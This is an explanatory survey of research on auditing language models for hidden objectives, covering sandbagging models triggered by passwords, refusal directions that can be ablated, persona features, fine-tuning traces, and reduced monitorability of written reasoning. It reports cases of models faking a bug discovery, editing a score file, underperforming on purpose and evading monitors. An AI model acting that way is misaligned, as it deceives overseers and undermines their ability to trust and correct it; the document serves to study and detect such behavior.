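Four teams auditing one model can't show which tools work in general. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore trained 56 versions of the language model Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, and had an AI agent audit them. The behaviors range from constant flattery to a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions.

Half of the models learned their behavior from documents describing it and half from conversations demonstrating it. Many of the models then confessed when asked, so the researchers trained them to stop. They used a milder method on half of the models and a stronger one, which directly penalized confessions, on the other half.

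The agent could always chat with the model, and in most runs it also had one extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and the audit counted as a success if any of them was right. These are some of the success rates over all the models:

| What the agent had | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat and raw text completion, with generated prompts | 58.0% |
| Chat and simulated user messages, with generated prompts | 53.2% |
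| Chat and prefilled answers, with generated prompts | 51.6% |
| Chat and steering toward honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools are all black-box, meaning they don't use the model's internals. In raw text completion, the model continues text outside the usual chat format. For simulated user messages, it writes what the user would say next, and for a prefilled answer, it continues from opening words the auditor has chosen. All three did no better than chat without a second AI model to generate many varied prompts.

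Steering toward honesty is a white-box tool, and it often made models admit to faults they didn't have, which sent the agent after false leads. The other white-box tools included sparse autoencoders, which approximate the activations x as

x ≈ b + Σ zⱼ · dⱼ.

Here each dⱼ is the direction of one feature, zⱼ is how strongly that feature is active (zero for most features), and b is a constant. Somebody still has to use the texts that activate each feature to work out what it stands for.

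The white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models trained on documents and given the milder training against confessions. On models with the stronger training, they lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. Sparse autoencoders added little overall but sometimes helped a lot. For example, one model argued against regulating AI whenever specific legislation came up. The agent discovered this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, which showed it features related to AI governance that it then asked about. Two of the black-box tools succeeded in 15 of 16.

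Relevant features didn't always lead to the right answer. Another model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test results into its code. The sparse autoencoder showed features about the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent kept asking general questions about coding and missed the cheating.

None of the white-box tools helped with a model that gave Anthropic researchers only positive feedback and behaved normally with everyone else. Sparse autoencoders, the logit lens and one other tool probably failed because they read activations from 50 generic prompts. A rule that applies only to Anthropic researchers may exist in the weights without affecting the activations until the model talks to one. Simulated user messages worked in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, depending on how the model had learned the behavior, because the model invented users who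 said they worked at Anthropic.

How a model had learned its behavior mattered about as much as the tool. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded on 51.3% of audits of the easiest models, which had learned from documents and had the milder training against confessions, but on only 22.2% for models that had learned from demonstrations and had the stronger training. The experiment didn't test whether documents leave one general idea for an auditor to find, as in S, while demonstrations leave many separate habits, as in H. A simpler explanation for part of the difference is that the best tool, which had a success rate of 86.6% on the easiest models, prompts the model for raw text, the format of the training documents.

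### Models that hide what they can do

Auditors also have to avoid accusing models that have nothing wrong with them. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, gave a team of auditors five models, two of which sandbagged, meaning they performed below their real ability on tests. Their makers had trained these two to imitate a weaker model unless the prompt contained a kind of password. The other three were harmless, but the makers had given two of them odd habits, such as using too many double negatives, to mislead the auditors.

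After 160 hours with transcripts, prompts and probes, the auditors had classified one of the five models correctly. They suspected all three harmless models, including one that was only a padded copy of a reference model they knew to be safe. The only model they considered fit for release, Cedar, was sandbagging. After another 80 hours, in which they were also allowed to train the models, their final classifications were right for two of the five. With so few models and a single team of auditors, these results are only a rough guide to how well the methods work.

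Probes did better than the final verdicts suggest. The auditors trained them to distinguish a model's activations when it played an honest character from its activations when it played a dishonest one. The probes gave Cedar high scores on many tests, and later analysis showed that the scores fell when Cedar received the password. But the double negatives also set off the probes, and the auditors didn't trust them enough to use them. The probes failed on Oak, the other sandbagging model.

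Taylor and colleagues tried sparse autoencoders only after the game, when they knew the answers. They found some suspicious features in Cedar and Oak, including ones related to programming errors and hedging. But in the ordinary Llama model that both came from, the most active feature on the tests concerned refusing unethical requests, which an auditor might also have found suspicious.

The training experiments give some indirect evidence about whether the problem is in one place. When the auditors trained Cedar on one correct answer to a science question, its score also rose by 17 percentage points on a set of hacking challenges and by 41 points at tic-tac-toe. A single mechanism may therefore have been lowering Cedar's scores on all these tasks. Oak underperformed only on the hacking challenges, and training it on other tasks did not improve its score there. Training it on one solved hacking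 challenge raised that score by about 35 points, but the auditors had run out of time before trying this and had classified Oak as harmless.

Oak's password was two spaces of indentation in the description of its tools, instead of the usual four. That looks more like one of H's rules than a plan to deceive. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that their training may have produced reflexes, without any understanding by the model that it is underperforming. They also acknowledge that a model with that understanding might be easier to catch by examining its internals.

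### One direction for refusal, or several

Most of these results are about detecting a problem. Researchers have to edit the network to learn where a tendency sits, and they have done this most extensively for refusal, a chat model's habit of declining harmful requests.

Arditi and colleagues, in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), averaged a model's activations over harmful requests and subtracted the average over harmless ones. The result is a direction r. To remove it from activations x, they computed

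x′ = x − (x · r̂) r̂,

where r̂ is r scaled to length 1. Chat models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions largely lost the ability to refuse when the researchers removed this direction at every layer and position. Adding r made the models refuse harmless requests. Since the same direction is both necessary and sufficient for refusal, this is strong evidence that a single direction controls the behavior.

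Later work found more than one such direction. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, summarizes two examples. Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that can each control refusal. Zhao and colleagues separated a direction for refusing from one for recognizing that a request is harmful. A prompt designed to get around a model's safeguards may suppress refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful, so an auditor could detect the problem in the activations even though the model complies.

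Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of harmful requests, of questions that leave out necessary information, and of requests for something the model can't do. They compared the directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. Typical values were between 0.4 and 0.6, or angles of roughly 53 to 66 degrees, and several pairs were close to right angles. Random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly at right angles, so most of these 11 are related but clearly distinct.

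When researchers removed the direction for harmful requests, refusals of those requests fell sharply. But the models still declined roughly 30% to 50% of the requests that were incomplete, unanswerable or beyond their abilities. An auditor who had tested only harmful requests would have concluded that one direction controlled all refusals.

By contrast, adding any of the 11 directions made the model refuse more requests of every kind, including harmless ones. The choice of direction mainly affected how it refused, such as whether it cited a policy or asked for more information.

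The same thing would happen in robot H. Its rules may favor north for many different reasons, but all their votes go into one total. Adding ten votes to that total sends H north whatever the reasons were. An auditor who saw only this edit might conclude that going north had a single cause, when the edit changed the total that combines many causes. Joad and colleagues mostly read activations just before the model begins its answer, when it has probably almost settled on whether to refuse, so their results fit this explanation. A direction like this helps an auditor monitor or change how often a model refuses, but it doesn't show which requests the model will refuse.

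### A persona behind many kinds of misbehavior

Refusal is a fairly simple behavior, but researchers have also looked for a shared cause behind a more varied one called emergent misalignment. This happens when a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples, such as risky financial advice, starts to misbehave in unrelated conversations.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, used a sparse autoencoder to look for features that would push an ordinary model toward such misbehavior. The most effective one responds strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters, and also responds to prompts that try to bypass a model's safeguards by asking it to play a different character. Wang and colleagues call it the "toxic persona" feature and think it represents a kind of character with consistent traits.

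This would explain why narrow training has such broad effects. The model could start acting like a character it had already learned from its training data, instead of learning a separate rule for every kind of bad behavior. An auditor could then watch a single feature for signs of many problems.

But the feature that best produces misbehavior may not be the only one that does. A persona also differs from a goal. An auditor who reads "loading bay" in S's entry knows where S will go, while one who reads "morally questionable character" has only a general idea of what a model might do. If such models do adopt a character, it may not be very stable, since Graham and colleagues found that the models often contradict themselves.

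### Traces that the planting leaves behind

The flaws in auditing games may be unusually easy to find because of how researchers plant them. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied 33 models that had received extra training, or fine-tuning, on a narrow subject. For each one, they ran 10,000 ordinary texts through the model and through a copy from before the fine-tuning. They then computed the average difference

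δⱼ = average of (h_after − h_before) at word position j,

where h is the activations in a middle layer and j covers the first five positions. (Positions are words or parts of words.) The texts had nothing to do with the subject of the fine-tuning, but the differences revealed it anyway. Translated into words, the difference for a model trained on false facts about baking included "culinary". When the researchers added a larger dose of the difference to the model's activations and asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, the model began to write about baking cakes.

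They then had an AI agent try to work out what each model's fine-tuning had been about. An agent that could see these results and ask five questions identified the general subject for 91% of the models. An agent without the results identified it for only 39%, even with 50 questions. When a more detailed description was required, the agent with the results succeeded for 30% of the models and the agent without them for 1%.

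White-box evidence helped far more in Minder and colleagues' experiments than in those by Sheshadri and colleagues. One likely reason is that Minder and colleagues compared each model with a copy from before fine-tuning, which removes nearly everything the fine-tuning didn't change. Another is that their black-box agents lacked the generated prompts that worked so well in the other study. An outside auditor may not have an earlier copy, and if an objective arose gradually in ordinary training, there might be no clear point before it to compare against.

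Minder and colleagues suspect the traces are a form of overfitting. If every training example is about cakes, the model can improve its predictions by leaning toward cakes whatever the input. They tested this by replacing each fine-tuned model's activity along δ with the original model's. After the replacement, the models got worse at predicting their fine-tuning data, and two of the three got better at predicting ordinary text.

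Adding unrelated text to the fine-tuning data weakened the traces. When the data contained as much unrelated text as text about the planted facts, the agents could no longer reliably identify even the general subject. Some models also learned the planted facts less well, but this was a serious problem for only one of the three. The kind of broad training that turns a raw language model into a chat assistant left little or no readable trace.

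The traces are therefore a reason to doubt that unwanted objectives generally sit in one place. Narrow fine-tuning pushes the activations in a constant direction, so a planted objective may be localized because of how it was trained into the model. Minder and colleagues expect more varied training to leave weaker and more distributed signals. Sheshadri and colleagues likewise warn that their models may be easier to audit than ones whose bad behavior emerges more diffusely. Neither group measured how distributed a naturally acquired objective is.

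### What auditors read in current models

Auditors of current models usually don't know in advance what is wrong, if anything is. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* applies its lens to transcripts from Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. In one transcript, the model failed to find a bug in some software, so it decided to insert one and report it as a discovery. The lens showed "panic" when the model changed course and "fake" before it had written anything that suggested deception. In another, the model was supposed to improve a system's performance but instead edited the file that recorded the score. The lens showed "manipulation" while the model typed the false numbers.

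An auditor could have caught both actions by reading the transcripts. The lens adds evidence that the model represented the bug and the numbers as false, which makes an innocent mistake less likely.

In a test Anthropic had used before, Claude Sonnet 4.5 learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. The model did not attempt blackmail in any of 180 runs, but the lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional" early in the prompt. The researchers then ablated the directions for 28 such words and word fragments. After this change, the model said the situation was a test in 3% of runs, down from 71%, and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180.

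So recognizing the test was part of what had kept the model from blackmail. In the other 93% of runs, the model still didn't attempt blackmail, usually because it considered it wrong. The edit located something that restrained the tendency to blackmail, but didn't show where that tendency comes from.

A training experiment on Claude Haiku 4.5 gives better evidence about how widely a disposition can spread. The researchers trained the model to write reflections on its principles when somebody interrupted a task to ask for them. It then behaved more honestly even when nobody interrupted. To see whether the ideas in these reflections caused the improvement, they ablated the directions for words such as "ethical" and "honestly" in both the original and the trained model. They used 176 words on a test of whether the model would admit to having faked a bug, and 63 on a test of whether it would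 follow hidden instructions to deceive users. Lower scores are better:

| Test | Original model | Trained model | Original, ablated | Trained, ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admitting to a faked bug | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Refusing to deceive users | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.23 |

On the first test, the ablation reduced the advantage of the trained model from 0.18 to 0.03, so these directions carried nearly all of the improvement. On the second, the advantage fell only from 0.33 to 0.25. About three-quarters of it survived, and the researchers think the rest of the effect runs through other words or through changes the lens doesn't show. Even within one model, then, the effects of the same training were concentrated in a known set of directions for one behavior and mostly outside it for another. (And 176 directions is already a lot more than one.)

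An auditor can also misread the words the lens shows. The researchers applied the lens to a model that MacDiarmid and colleagues had trained first on documents about cheating at programming tasks and then on real programming tasks, where it learned to cheat. Words such as "fake" and "secretly" appeared even when the task was to write a function for checking credit card numbers. But these words were already common after training on the documents alone, when they may have reflected what the model had read more than what it was inclined to do. Practice at cheating then made them more frequent.

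The researchers say that their lens has several limits. It can show only concepts that correspond to a single word or part of a word in the model's vocabulary. It lists concepts without showing how they relate, so "user", "deceive" and "refuse" could mean very different things depending on how the model combines them. Its results are mostly unreadable in the first third of the layers, and sometimes elsewhere.

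Most importantly for the choice between S and H, the lens shows only part of what a model computes. The researchers found that models depend on the representations the lens reads when they have to combine information flexibly, as in reasoning with several steps, but that more automatic processing can go on without them. A bad behavior that a model has practiced enough might therefore never appear in the lens. For example, the lens has a reasonable chance of showing a model working out how to deceive somebody, but it may not show a habit that happens to deceive people.

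### Written reasoning

Many models also write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. This gives auditors another place to look, and reading it takes no special tools. Like the lens, it is more useful for catching plans than habits. Taylor and colleagues point out that their sandbagging models never had to reason about when to underperform, because training had built the policy in directly. A model that had to work out when to underperform might reveal its plan in the chain of thought.

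Written reasoning has recently become a less dependable source. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledged that misbehavior was harder to detect by reading Astra's reasoning than by reading that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was less likely to write down incriminating information and better at controlling what it wrote. Forkast, a news site, reports that a measure of this control rose from 16.1% to 60.9%.

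When OpenAI's testers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could underperform on tests undetected and could sometimes carry out sabotage unnoticed. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides messages in innocent-looking text, and it says its findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitors. However, the LessWrong post *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes a passage from the system card, OpenAI's more detailed report on the model, which says that monitorability also fell in standard evaluations. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the same report's finding of "significantly lower" monitorability across most output lengths.

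OpenAI also reports that Astra is better aligned than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehavior. Astra may behave better, but if the monitors relied partly on written reasoning, some of the drop could come from Astra revealing less in it. Flags alone can't distinguish between these explanations, and OpenAI concludes that auditors need methods beyond reading the chain of thought.

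Astra's design may affect how much of their reasoning future models write down. According to Fortune (2026), Astra uses a looped transformer, a network that passes its activations through some of the same layers repeatedly, so it can do more of its reasoning before it writes anything. Several safety experts told Fortune that they worried less about Astra's own reasoning than about the precedent, since other companies might extend the technique until nobody could read a model's reasoning steps. One of these experts, Daniel Kokotajlo, used to work on governance at OpenAI. He has urged Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, to lead work on an industry-wide standard for keeping written reasoning monitorable.
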